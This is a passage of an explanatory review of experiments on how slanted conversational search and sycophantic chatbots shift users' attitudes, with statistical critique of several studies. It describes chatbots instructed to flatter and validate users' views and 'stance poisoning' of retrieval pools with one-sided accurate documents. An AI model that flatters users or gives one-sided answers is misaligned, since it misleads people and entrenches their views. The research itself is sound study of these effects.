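# How Opinion-Slanted Conversational Search Shifts Users' Attitudes, and Whether the Shift Lasts

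## Conversational search, slanted answers and how attitude change is measured

Conversational search lets people ask questions in ordinary language, over several turns if needed, and receive a written or spoken answer instead of a list of links. ChatGPT's web search, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity all work this way. On a disputed issue, such as whether a government should provide universal health care, the answer can favour one side. This may happen because the system found mostly documents from that side, or because someone instructed the underlying language model to argue for it. Researchers have run experiments to test whether using such slanted systems changes people's opinions. Fewer have questioned the same people again weeks or months later.

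### From question to written answer

*A Survey of Conversational Search* (Mo, Mao et al., 2024) divides the work of a conversational search system into query reformulation, clarification, retrieval and response generation. In its example of reformulation, a user asks what information retrieval is and then types "Tell me some of its famous scholars". A keyword engine treats the second line as a new search and cannot tell what "its" refers to. A conversational system uses the earlier turn to rewrite the line as a complete question. It may also ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question before it searches.

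Commercial systems rewrite users' queries a good deal. Google describes a "query fan-out", in which a question about a weedy lawn sets off several related searches at once, including one for herbicides and one for removing weeds without chemicals. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the chatbot may send more specific queries after seeing the first results and may draw on saved memories of the user. If someone once mentioned being vegan, their request for nearby restaurants can become a search for vegan ones.

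Conversational search systems usually use a method called retrieval-augmented generation, which Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. A language model on its own answers from information stored in its parameters during training. Lewis and colleagues connected the model to a searchable index of Wikipedia so that it could also look up information before writing. Operators can update the index without retraining the model, and answers can include references to their sources.

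Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, built a system of this type for an experiment with search that agreed with its users, stayed neutral or disagreed. It ran roughly like this:

1. The user types a question, say whether "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement, should receive federal money.
2. A retriever compares the question with stored passages and picks the closest. Software has already turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie near one another, and it does the same to the question.
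3. The system assembles a prompt, which is the text the language model will read. It holds the retrieved passages, the conversation so far and the operator's instructions.
4. The model writes an answer from the prompt, with or without links to the sources.

Apart from any links, the user sees nothing of the retrieval or the prompt.

### Where the slant enters

A conversational search system can be slanted through the documents it searches and the instructions it receives. Sharma and colleagues used both. Their neutral system searched a mixed pool of documents. The slanted versions searched only neutral documents and those supporting the chosen side, with instructions to favor that side in the answer. Neutral documents often set out both positions, so even a slanted system included some of the opposing view.

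A one-sided pool is the harder of the two to spot. Retrievers rank passages by relevance to the question, regardless of which side they take, so five excellent matches may all argue the same case. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines "stance poisoning", in which someone adds accurate documents to the pool that all lean one way. In tests on 210 controversial questions, the answers of four models leaned the same way as the added documents. Fact-checking does not catch this, because every claim can be true. The usual check that an answer is faithful to its sources does not catch it either, because a faithful summary of one-sided sources is one-sided. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) also identifies the leaning of the retrieved documents as the main driver of bias in the output, though it studies social stereotypes rather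 than opinions on policy.

To measure the slant of answers, Yang and colleagues had a separate model label each answer as for (+1), neutral (0) or against (-1), then averaged the labels over all the questions. They left out refusals. Scoring refusals as 0 would have made a system that had stopped answering look balanced.

Instructions can tell the model to weigh both sides or to press one when it uses the retrieved passages, but they cannot add evidence that the retriever missed. The model may fill the gap from its training, which can itself be slanted. Instructions can also be too strong. In pilot runs by Sharma and colleagues, a heavily slanted system repeated its opinion instead of answering the question, and users soon lost interest, so the researchers toned the prompts down. Researchers therefore choose how strong the slant in an experiment is, and when a slanted system fails to shift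 attitudes, one possible reason is that the slant was too weak.

### What the user brings

Psychologists use "attitude" for a person's evaluation of something and "belief" for a link between that thing and some attribute (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009, *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*). For example, favouring the death penalty is an attitude, while thinking that it reduces crime is a belief. An answer full of statistics might change the belief without changing the attitude, so it matters which one an experimenter asked about.

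Selective exposure is the tendency to seek information that supports one's existing view and avoid information that challenges it. The typical laboratory study that Hart and colleagues describe offered people a list of article titles, half on each side, and recorded which ones they picked. Conversational search has no such list, so researchers look at what people type. For example, a supporter of federal money for sanctuary cities who asks about the benefits of that funding has made an attitude-consistent query. Sharma and colleagues measured selective exposure as the share of a person's queries that were consistent with their prior view minus the share that were inconsistent.

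Confirmation bias is a broader idea. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, defines it as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. He mainly means unwitting behaviour, as opposed to a lawyer deliberately building a one-sided case. Because the bias includes interpretation, a person can show it even while reading a balanced answer, by giving more weight to the side they already agree with.

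Attitude polarisation means moving further in the direction one already leaned. In the classic example, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave mixed evidence on capital punishment to students who supported or opposed it, and reported that the two groups moved further apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, object that the label covers two different changes. They regard a move from a moderate to an extreme position as genuine polarisation, but would sooner call a move from neutral to moderate "articulating a position".

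A study's rating scale determines whether it can tell these apart. Sharma and colleagues used a six-point scale with no midpoint to make people take a side, so someone with no opinion has to pick 3 or 4. If that person picks 4 and later moves to 5, the change looks like a supporter becoming more supportive, though the person may only have formed an opinion.

### The basic experiment

In nearly all the research, participants rate their attitude to an issue, are randomly assigned to a system, use it for a session, and then answer the same attitude question again. The outcome is the change between the two ratings, compared across groups.

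Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so researchers can attribute a difference in how far the groups' attitudes move to the systems. The comparison group matters because ratings also shift for reasons unrelated to slant. For example, extreme answers tend to drift back toward the middle, and a person at the top of the scale cannot go higher.

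The measured effect of a slanted search system depends on the comparison group. A comparison with users of a neutral search system isolates the effect of the slant, while a comparison with people who received no information also includes the effect of everything else in the session. Some chatbot researchers use an active control, a group that talks to a chatbot about an unrelated topic, which controls for the experience of chatting but not for learning about the topic being studied.

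Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, give a formal version of this reasoning. Each person has three potential ratings of a policy: the ones they would give after favourable information, after unfavourable information, and after no information. The effect of the favourable information on that person is the first rating minus the third. Each person experiences only one condition, so nobody can observe both ratings, but researchers can estimate the average effect by subtracting one group's mean rating from another's.

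Comparing group averages can reveal backlash, meaning movement away from the information, but cannot rule it out. If opponents of a policy who saw favourable evidence end up, on average, more opposed than opponents who saw none, at least some of them must have become more opposed because of the evidence. If they end up less opposed on average, a few may still have become more opposed while the rest moved toward the evidence.

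The experiments differ most in how they set the slant. One approach sets it relative to the user. An agreeing system leans toward the user's existing view, an opposing system leans against it, and a neutral system favours neither side (some papers write "consonant" for agreeing and "dissonant" for opposing). In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, the software used the participant's first rating to select the matching version. *Confronting Core Issues* applies the same approach to plain text, using the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against each participant's position on an issue central to them.

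The other approach fixes the slant to one side of the issue, whatever the user thinks. Guess and Coppock did this without a chatbot. They asked Americans whether they supported stricter gun laws and later showed them, at random, either no evidence, graphs linking strict laws to less gun violence, or graphs linking them to more.

The choice affects which comparisons are fair. When the slant is set relative to each user's own view, the group that gets agreeing answers and the group that gets opposing answers both include supporters and opponents of the policy. With a single system that always supports the policy, only supporters get agreement and only opponents get resistance, and the two groups may differ in many other ways. Randomly assigning people to one of two fixed-side systems, one for each side, avoids this problem.

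### Two scores for one change

Suppose that higher ratings mean more support for a policy. Call the rating before the session "pre" and the rating after it "post". Researchers turn the difference into a score in two ways:

Confirmatory attitude change is s(post - pre), where s is +1 for people who supported the policy beforehand and -1 for people who opposed it.

The shift toward the system is b(post - pre), where pre and post are the user's attitude scores before and after using the system, and b is +1 if the system supports the policy and -1 if it opposes it.

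For example, an opponent who starts at 2 on the six-point scale, uses a supporting system and ends at 3 has a raw change of +1. Their confirmatory change is -1 × (3 - 2) = -1, because they moved away from their prior view. Their shift toward the system is +1 × (3 - 2) = +1, because they moved in the direction the system leaned. The table shows this case and three others in which the user moves one step in the system's direction.

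| Prior view | System | Pre | Post | Confirmatory change | Shift toward the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Supports the policy | 2 | 3 | -1 | +1 |
| Opponent | Opposes the policy | 2 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Supporter | Supports the policy | 5 | 6 | +1 | +1 |
| Supporter | Opposes the policy | 5 | 4 | -1 | +1 |

For any one person, the shift toward the system equals s × b × the confirmatory change, where s × b is +1 when the system agrees with the user and -1 when it opposes them. The two scores are therefore identical when the system agrees, and equal in size but opposite in sign when it opposes. A neutral system has no side, so b is undefined and only the confirmatory score applies.

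The average on one score can be zero even when the other score shows a large effect. If 50 supporters and 50 opponents all use a supporting system and all move up one step, the mean shift toward the system is +1, but the mean confirmatory change is 0 because the supporters' +1 and the opponents' −1 cancel out. If each group instead moves one step away from the other, the mean confirmatory change is +1 and the mean shift toward the system is 0.

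Unlike either score, attitude extremity measures how far a person's attitude lies from the middle of the scale. The middle of a six-point scale is 3.5, so the opponent who went from 2 to 3 dropped from an extremity of 1.5 to 0.5. If the same person had moved from 2 to 6, confirmatory change would be -4, but extremity would have risen to 2.5. Some researchers, such as Guess and Coppock in the appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, instead count people as extreme if their first rating fell in the top or bottom quarter of all ratings.

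Perceived extremeness is a judgement about somebody else's position, so a change in it does not show that the participant's own attitude has moved. After the session, Sharma and colleagues showed participants two new articles, one that agreed with their view and one that opposed it, and asked how extreme each was. They then subtracted the opposing article's rating from the agreeing article's rating. A more negative result means that the other side looks more extreme by comparison.

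### Percentage points, Cohen's d and significance

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. If three of a person's five queries favour their prior view and two go against it, the gap is 60% minus 40%, or 20 percentage points. Researchers often use the same unit for attitudes on a scale from 0 to 100, where one step of a six-point rating corresponds to 20 points.

Cohen's d makes results from different scales comparable by dividing the difference between two group means by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, but researchers use these labels loosely, and Hart and colleagues call 0.36 moderate.

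The effect size d depends on which standard deviation the difference between groups is divided by, so it helps to check which one a study used. Suppose people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, but the changes in their ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.7 because most people barely move. A difference of 0.35 points between two groups is then d = 0.5 using the standard deviation of the changes and about 0.23 using that of the ratings.

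Researchers judge statistical significance by the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the systems had identical effects. By convention, they call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Sharma and colleagues also label values between 0.05 and 0.1 "marginal" and treat them as partial support for a hypothesis, a looser standard than many researchers accept. Significance also depends on sample size, so a trivial shift can be significant with thousands of participants, while a sizeable one can fail to reach significance with a few dozen per group.

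## An experiment with search that agreed, stayed neutral or disagreed

Research on slanted conversational search largely starts with two experiments in *Generative Echo Chamber?* by Sharma and colleagues. Study 1 compared ordinary web search with neutral conversational search. Study 2 compared conversational systems that agreed with the user, stayed neutral or disagreed. The paper won a best paper award at CHI 2024, a large conference on how people use computers.

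### How the experiments worked

The participants were fluent English speakers in the United States who signed up through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each got one of three topics at random: whether the government should provide universal health care, whether sanctuary cities should receive federal funding, or whether student loan debt should be eliminated through forgiveness or bankruptcy. The researchers wanted topics on which most people already had an opinion but could still learn something from a search.

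For each topic, the researchers collected 47 documents, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and 9 were neutral. Every system in Study 1 searched only these documents, so the available information was the same across systems. That would not have been possible in a comparison of Google with ChatGPT.

Study 1 had 115 participants. Forty used a web search page that listed the title and first 200 characters of each matching document, and they clicked on a title to read the rest. Another 38 used a conversational system in which GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote answers from the retrieved passages. The remaining 37 used the same system with links to its sources. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to stay neutral in both conversational versions.

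Participants first rated their attitude to the topic and their familiarity with it. They then made at least three search queries to prepare for an essay of 50 to 100 words. After writing it, they rated their attitude and familiarity again. Finally, they read two articles that had not come up in the search, one supporting their view and one opposing it. The study took about 20 minutes.

Participants gave their second attitude rating after writing the essay, so a change could come from the search, the writing or both. Someone who has just argued for a position in writing may feel more committed to it.

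Sharma and colleagues scored six outcomes, all relative to the view that the person reported at the start. Besides confirmatory attitude change, they measured how far a person's queries leaned toward that view (confirmatory queries) and how extreme the two articles seemed (perceived extremeness, where a negative score means that the opposing article seemed more extreme). The other three were:

- Confirmatory arguments: the share of essay sentences that supported the prior view minus the share that opposed it.
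- Confirmatory agreement: how much the person agreed with the article on their own side, from 1 to 5, minus how much they agreed with the other one.
- Confirmatory trust: the same subtraction for trust in the two articles.

Two researchers classified the queries and essay sentences by hand, without knowing which system the person had used. Both classified the same fifth of the material to check that they agreed, and one then did the rest. Their agreement was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 for queries and 0.95 for sentences (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

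### Neutral chat compared with web search

The table gives the average scores in Study 1. The last column is the p-value for any difference among the three groups.

| Outcome | Web search | Chat without references | Chat with references | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory queries (points) | 1.5 | 15.0 | 16.2 | 0.01 |
| Confirmatory attitude change | 0.03 | 0.08 | -0.08 | 0.60 |
| Confirmatory arguments (points) | 35.4 | 34.8 | 34.8 | 0.998 |
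| Confirmatory agreement | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 | 0.002 |
| Confirmatory trust | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Perceived extremeness | -0.53 | -1.11 | -1.08 | 0.21 |

Web searchers' queries hardly leaned at all, while chat users' queries leaned toward their own view by 15 or 16 percentage points. The differences from web search were medium to large (d = 0.76 without references and 0.60 with them), but they look more modest when counted in queries. People made only three or four queries each, so each query moves this score by about 30 points. A gap of 14 points is therefore equivalent to roughly half of chat users replacing one neutral query with one that favoured their side.

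Even so, most queries favoured neither side. Sharma and colleagues report that 20% favoured the participant's view and 5% opposed it. They give these percentages for participants in general, but they probably describe only the group that chatted without references. The 15-point difference exactly matches that group's, while the average over all three groups is closer to 11.

One possible reason for the one-sided questions is that people write more when they chat, which leaves more room for opinions. One participant opened by saying that college in the USA is "disgusting overpriced and greedy", which few people would type into a keyword search.

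Attitudes barely changed in any of the three groups, despite the more one-sided questions, and all three groups' essays leaned toward their prior views by the same amount. The researchers suggest that the neutral answers stayed fairly balanced even when the questions were not. With only about 40 people per group, though, the study could easily have missed a small or medium effect on attitudes.

The groups did differ in how they judged the two new articles. On the agreement measure, chat users favoured the article on their own side by about one point more than web searchers did. They also showed a larger gap in trust, although only the chat group with references differed significantly from web search. Sharma and colleagues count both results as polarisation. But people rated the articles only once, so it is unclear whether chat widened the gap or web search narrowed it.

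The query score also leaves out clicks, which web searchers used to favour their own side. On average, they clicked on 4.48 documents that agreed with them and 3.28 that disagreed. Chat users did not make this choice, because the system selected the passages for them. They may have been about as selective in their questions as web searchers were in their clicks.

### Agreeing, neutral and opposing systems

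For Study 2, the researchers recruited 148 new people and randomly gave them either an agreeing or an opposing system. The 75 people who had chatted with the neutral system in Study 1 served as the neutral group. About half of each group used a version with references, but the researchers combined the two versions because references had made no difference in Study 1.

The next table shows the average scores and the p-values for each pair of groups. "No" means that the difference was not significant and the paper gives no exact value.

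| Outcome | Agreeing | Neutral | Opposing | Agreeing vs neutral | Agreeing vs opposing | Neutral vs opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory queries (points) | 42.9 | 15.6 | 12.3 | <0.001 | <0.001 | No |
| Confirmatory attitude change | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.053 | No | No |
| Confirmatory arguments (points) | 51.7 | 34.8 | 15.6 | 0.09 | <0.001 | 0.05 |
| Confirmatory agreement | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 | 0.04 | <0.001 | 0.38 |
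| Confirmatory trust | 1.24 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.094 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Perceived extremeness | -1.63 | -1.09 | -1.03 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.96 |

The largest effect was on what people asked. Queries to the agreeing system leaned toward the user's own view by 42.9 points, compared with 15.6 points for the neutral system (d = 1.01), a difference of about one extra one-sided query per person. Queries to the opposing system leaned by 12.3 points, almost the same as for the neutral system, although the researchers had hoped it would lead people to ask more balanced questions.

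Both slanted systems seem to have pulled users' essays toward the side they favored, by about the same amount. Compared with the neutral group, users of the agreeing system wrote essays that leaned 17 points further toward their prior view, while users of the opposing system wrote essays that leaned 19 points less toward it. The paper reports an effect size of d = 0.7 for the agreeing system, but its means and standard deviations give 0.37, close to the 0.36 it reports for the opposing system.

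Attitudes followed a different pattern, with users of the agreeing system moving 0.27 points further in the direction they already leaned. This is equivalent to about 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, or as if one user in four had moved one point on the original scale and the rest had not moved. The effect size was d = 0.39, based on the standard deviation of the changes.

The opposing system argued against users' existing views, so its confirmatory change of 0.08 is a shift of -0.08 toward the system's side. On average, users ended up very slightly further from that side than they had started. With 75 people and a standard deviation of 0.73, the 95% confidence interval for the shift runs from about -0.25 to +0.09. That interval includes zero, so the opposing system had no detectable persuasive effect, and there is no good evidence of backlash either.

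Lack of room on the scale cannot explain this difference, because a supporter who starts at 5 can move four steps against but only one step further in favour. Users of the opposing system may have been more guarded, since they noticed the slant more than users of the agreeing system did. They may also have learned the other side's arguments well enough to use them in an essay without finding them convincing.

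People who had used the agreeing system also favoured the article on their own side more strongly than the neutral group did. The difference was significant for ratings of agreement but only marginally significant for trust and perceived extremeness. The opposing system did not clearly change any of the three ratings.

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the agreeing group differed significantly from the neutral group only in its queries and in its agreement with the articles. The other four differences had p-values between 0.05 and 0.1, so Sharma and colleagues' conclusion that the agreeing system led to significantly more polarisation on all their measures is too strong.

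### The proposed loop between questions and answers

The "echo chamber" in the paper's title is a feedback loop. For example, a supporter of sanctuary cities asks about the benefits of funding them, and the system finds passages on those benefits and writes a favourable answer. This encourages the user to ask for more arguments in favour, and their opinion hardens over several rounds.

The experiments tested some steps of this loop better than others. Study 1 found that people's opinions show up in their questions when they chat. The researchers report no measurements of whether one-sided questions get one-sided answers. In Study 2 they set the slant themselves, so the answers leaned one way regardless of what people asked.

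There is better evidence that answers affect the next question. Everyone types their first query before seeing an answer, so random assignment should make the first queries similar in the agreeing and opposing groups. The 31-point gap between those groups must then have come mostly from later queries. But the researchers gave each session a single score and did not publish scores by turn, so readers can't tell whether the questions became steadily more one-sided or changed once and then stayed the same.

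It is also unclear why people asked more one-sided questions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that chatting resembles a social interaction, in which people tend to adopt the other's way of talking and speak more freely to someone who agrees with them. One of their examples points to a simpler explanation. A user wrote "Yeah, give me that information please" and then asked for arguments in favour of sanctuary cities, apparently accepting an offer from the system. If that happened often, part of the increase came from the system's suggestions, and users may not have become more biased.

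The last step, from one-sided questions and answers to a stronger opinion, has the least support. Study 1 found more one-sided questions but no change in attitude. In Study 2, one-sided questions and attitude change both increased in the agreeing group, but the researchers did not test whether the people who asked the most one-sided questions also changed their attitudes most. Even that link would not have shown that the questions caused the change, because people who are keen to defend their view might do both.

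In Study 1, chat users spent an average of 117 seconds reading answers that agreed with them and 79 seconds reading answers that disagreed. They may have paid more attention to agreeable answers, or they may have had more of them to read, since people who ask for arguments on their own side get more of those arguments. Reading time alone cannot separate the two explanations.

### People rarely clicked on the references

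Companies often present links to sources as a way for users to check an answer. In these experiments, people clicked on an average of 0.43 references per session, or about one for every eight questions, so at least 57% of them clicked on none. Adding references had no clear effect on what people asked or how their views changed.

People using a real news site clicked about as rarely, so the low number may not be due only to the task, in which nobody had much to lose from a poor essay. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment at *The Washington Post* that tested AI answers citing up to five of the newspaper's articles. Readers opened a cited article after about 14% of searches.

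Skipping the sources does little harm if the answer is right. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment by Kaiser and colleagues in which people used either Google or ChatGPT to find the best of several options. The ChatGPT users visited fewer outside websites but did no worse at the task. Skipping the sources becomes a problem when the answer is wrong and users have no reason to doubt it. *The Chat-Chamber Effect*, which examined ChatGPT's answers to questions about LGBTQ politicians, found that the chatbot could give false information that suited users' attitudes, and that users did not check it.

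References would also have done little to correct the slant in Study 2. The slanted systems left out the other side's documents, so a user who followed every link would still not have found an article written to argue the opposite side.

### How well the findings hold up

The main problem with Study 2 is its neutral group. Those 75 people had taken part in Study 1, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to a neutral or a slanted system. The people who signed up later may have been different, or the news may have changed how they thought about health care or student debt. The analysis adjusts for age, gender, education, income, experience with chatbots, topic and prior attitude, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

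The two studies also share the same neutral chat group, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. If those users, by chance, asked unusually one-sided questions, that would exaggerate the difference from web search in Study 1 and understate the effect of the agreeing system in Study 2.

Comparing only the agreeing and opposing groups avoids this problem, because the researchers randomly assigned people to those two groups. The agreeing group still asked far more one-sided questions, wrote more one-sided essays and favoured the article on their own side more strongly (p < 0.001 for each). The difference in attitude change, 0.27 against 0.08, was not significant. The finding about questions is therefore much more secure than the finding about attitudes, which depends on a comparison with people from an earlier study.

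That comparison was already borderline, at p = 0.053. The researchers adjusted their p-values for comparing three systems in pairs but not for testing six outcomes. With a simple correction for six tests, an overall result would need a p-value below about 0.008. The results for queries, essays and agreement with the articles would meet that threshold, but those for attitude change (p = 0.04), trust and perceived extremeness would not.

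The study was also too small to be conclusive. An experiment with 75 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about d = 0.46, and would often miss a true difference of 0.39, the size the researchers found for attitudes. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects that reach significance, so the true effect may be smaller than 0.39.

The paper gives two sample sizes for Study 2, 213 in the introduction and 223 in the section on participants. The three groups of 73, 75 and 75 add up to 223, so 213 is probably a typing error.

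Sharma and colleagues did not contact participants again, so their results cover only the few minutes after the search. They mention several other limitations. Real searches are not confined to 47 documents or aimed at a short essay, and may run much longer than three or four queries. The slanted systems combined one-sided documents with one-sided instructions, which may have made them more slanted than an unintentionally biased commercial product. But a chatbot without retrieved documents to constrain it might cater to its users more than the neutral system did. The researchers also looked only at averages, although some people are much more willing than others to read opposing views.

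Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either study. One obstacle is that the researchers release the prompts for the slanted systems only on request, to prevent misuse. Rathje and colleagues have since tested chatbots that agree or disagree with their users, but did not repeat this search experiment.

The closest follow-up to Study 1 is by Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*. They asked 194 people to research a debated topic, such as school uniforms or a ban on bottled water, with either a search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. Attitudes changed in much the same way in both groups:

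| Attitude after the session | Chatbot | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Stronger | 16.3% | 17.7% |
| Weaker | 12.2% | 11.5% |
| Switched sides | 5.1% | 3.1% |

Yu and Karatoprak Ersen used a newer model and unrestricted sources, and their result fits the lack of attitude change in Study 1. The support is loose because they designed their study to measure learning and treated attitude change as exploratory. Most of their participants lived in sub-Saharan Africa, and the topics were less politically charged. They did not classify which side each query favored, so their study does not test the finding that chat users ask more one-sided questions.

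### Do one-sided questions lead to one-sided beliefs?

Leung and Urminsky (2025) tested whether one-sided questions lead to one-sided answers that then change people's beliefs, a step that Sharma and colleagues left out. Their paper, *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants in total. They call a search "directionally narrow" if its wording leans one way, such as "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health benefits and risks".

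Participants first gave their beliefs about six topics, including caffeine, nuclear energy and bitcoin, and the search term they would use to learn more about each. The terms leaned slightly toward people's beliefs, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. Most terms were neutral, and between 9% and 34% leaned either way, depending on the topic. The correlation was higher, at 0.34, when people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about.

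People who choose search terms that favor what they already believe seldom do so on purpose. Dunaway (2025), in *The silent force behind online echo chambers?*, quotes Leung as saying that it happens "sometimes without even realizing it". In the studies that asked, between 5% and 11% of participants said they had done it deliberately, and the results held when the researchers left those people out.

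Leung and Urminsky tested the effect of narrow searches by randomly assigning people search terms. For example, some people searched Google for "nuclear energy is good" and others for "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs differed in the direction of the assigned term on all six subjects, from d = 0.29 for crime rates to d = 1.39 for nuclear energy. In a separate check, people who saw the same caffeine results under different search terms did not differ in their beliefs, so the effect came from the results rather than the wording of the search.

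ChatGPT's answers had similar effects. People who read its response to one query differed from those who read its response to the opposite query by about half a standard deviation in their beliefs about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, even though the responses also mentioned the other side. For nuclear energy, the effect was well below that of Google results, perhaps because ChatGPT's answers were more balanced. The researchers assigned the queries and measured beliefs only afterwards, so the study shows that the groups differed but not that anyone's existing belief became stronger. It therefore does not support the statement in Dunaway's article that ChatGPT users came away with stronger beliefs.

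One study asked 751 people what they thought about caffeine before and after they searched Google, using either their own search term or a balanced one. Beliefs before the search predicted beliefs afterwards more strongly among people who used their own terms (a slope of 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the balanced term). The direction of the search term accounted for only about 0.045 of the 0.64, or 7%. Narrow searching therefore helps keep old beliefs in place, but most of the stability has other causes.

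Leung and Urminsky also tried to reduce the effect. Asking people to do a second search did not help, although that study had only 130 participants. Asking people beforehand to imagine how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs roughly halved the gap between the two sides. Changing the results worked more reliably. In one study, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental ability. Some got the most relevant answer, and others got one that covered several perspectives. Those who got the broader answer had a more positive view of ageing afterwards, and they found that answer just as useful and relevant.

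This result is more hopeful than the opposing system's result in Study 2, but the topics were very different. Few people have a strong personal stake in caffeine, and Leung and Urminsky warn that broader results may have less effect on politically polarised topics, where people resist changing their minds. The interventions also differed, since a broad answer gives both sides while the opposing system mostly argued for one.

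Some commercial systems already broaden searches sometimes. When the researchers entered "nuclear energy is good" into the AI version of Microsoft's Bing, it searched for the pros and cons of nuclear energy instead. It did not do this for every query, and the researchers still found the narrow search effect in an experiment on caffeine that used the AI version of Bing.

### Narrow searching beyond opinions

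Chat can also narrow what people look for when they have no opinion to defend. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked 362 residents of New York and New Jersey to find an event they would like to attend among roughly 4,000 in New York City. Some used menus and a search box, some used only a chatbot, and some had both. One in 20 participants had a chance to win a ticket to the event they chose, which gave them a reason to search carefully.

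The catalogue had three main categories: music, sports, and arts and theatre. Chat users searched an average of 1.10 of them, compared with 1.87 for people with menus and 1.62 for people with both. Chat users also averaged 1.17 searches for things the catalogue did not contain, compared with 0.60 for people with menus and 0.36 for people with both. One chat user asked for food events, which the menu would have shown were not in the catalogue.

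Allu and Kagan call this an echo chamber and cite Sharma and colleagues, but the cause is different. Allu and Kagan's chat users searched narrowly because they could not see what was available. In Study 1, the web search page also started with an empty box, so the lack of a menu cannot explain why chat users asked more one-sided questions than web search users.

The narrower searches may have led to worse choices. People who used only chat valued their chosen event at $24.97 on average, compared with $30.44 for people who had both chat and menus. The difference between chat alone and menus alone was not significant overall, but it was large among people who started with no event in mind. Because the researchers assigned the systems at random, they can say that chat narrowed the searches. They are more cautious about whether this caused the lower valuations, since people who explore more may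 simply be more interested in the task.

Using a newer language model made no difference, but the comparison was narrow because all the models received the same list of events and differed only in how they described it. A better model might still help if it could suggest categories that the user had not thought of.

At *The Washington Post*, AI answers had the opposite effect. During October and early November 2024, Lee and colleagues randomly selected some of 37,561 readers to see an AI answer above the usual search results. These readers took in information on a wider range of topics. The effective number of topics per person, which gives less weight to topics a person barely touches, rose from 4.58 to 5.55. Readers also had more information in common.

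The answers combined material from several articles, which probably explains the difference from the events experiment. When the researchers counted only the articles that people opened, the range of topics each person read about did not differ significantly between the groups. They inferred each answer's topics from the articles it cited, without analysing its text. Their measures did not cover viewpoints, so a reader could have learned about more topics while seeing only one side of each.

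## Later experiments with chatbots that agree or disagree with the user

Sharma and colleagues could not determine whether agreeing with people strengthens their attitudes, partly because they had only about 75 people per group. Several later experiments used larger samples and ordinary chatbots that did not search a fixed pool of documents. Most were designed to study sycophancy, a language model's tendency to validate users by agreeing with them, flattering them or presenting mainly arguments for their side.

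### Sycophantic chatbots and political attitudes

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on political issues with 3,285 participants in total. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were of their view. They then had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o and gave both ratings again. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the four versions of the conversation:

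- Sycophantic: the researchers told the model to validate and affirm the participant's perspective.
- Disagreeable: they told it to question the participant's beliefs and open them up to other perspectives.
- Unprompted: the model discussed gun control without special instructions.
- Control: the model talked about owning dogs and cats.

The second experiment repeated this design with GPT-5 and 1,019 people, and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

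According to Iyer's *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (2025), a sycophantic chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04 points. A disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group, and it also made people less certain.

These changes are small. The 2.68-point rise in extremity is about half the 5-point confirmatory attitude change that Sharma and colleagues found for their agreeing system. The two can be compared because, for anyone who stays on the same side of the midpoint, a rise in extremity is a confirmatory attitude change. The difference could mean that the smaller study overestimated the effect, but the scales and comparison groups also differed.

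The disagreeable chatbot moved people toward the middle, but Sharma and colleagues' opposing system had no detectable effect. A shift of 2 points would have been easy to miss with 75 people. The instructions may also have mattered, because questioning someone's beliefs is gentler than arguing for the other side.

The unprompted model did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 270 people, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.24, so the experiment could have missed a smaller effect. Still, the paper's title describes what happened when researchers told a model to be sycophantic, and the experiment provides no good evidence that GPT-4o entrenched political views without such instructions.

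Unmodified chatbots may behave differently on personal matters. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a validating, challenging or unmodified chatbot. People who used the unmodified chatbot enjoyed the conversation about as much, and engaged with the problem about as deeply, as those who used the validating one. These outcomes are not attitudes, so the result does not contradict the one on gun control.

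### Selected facts or validation

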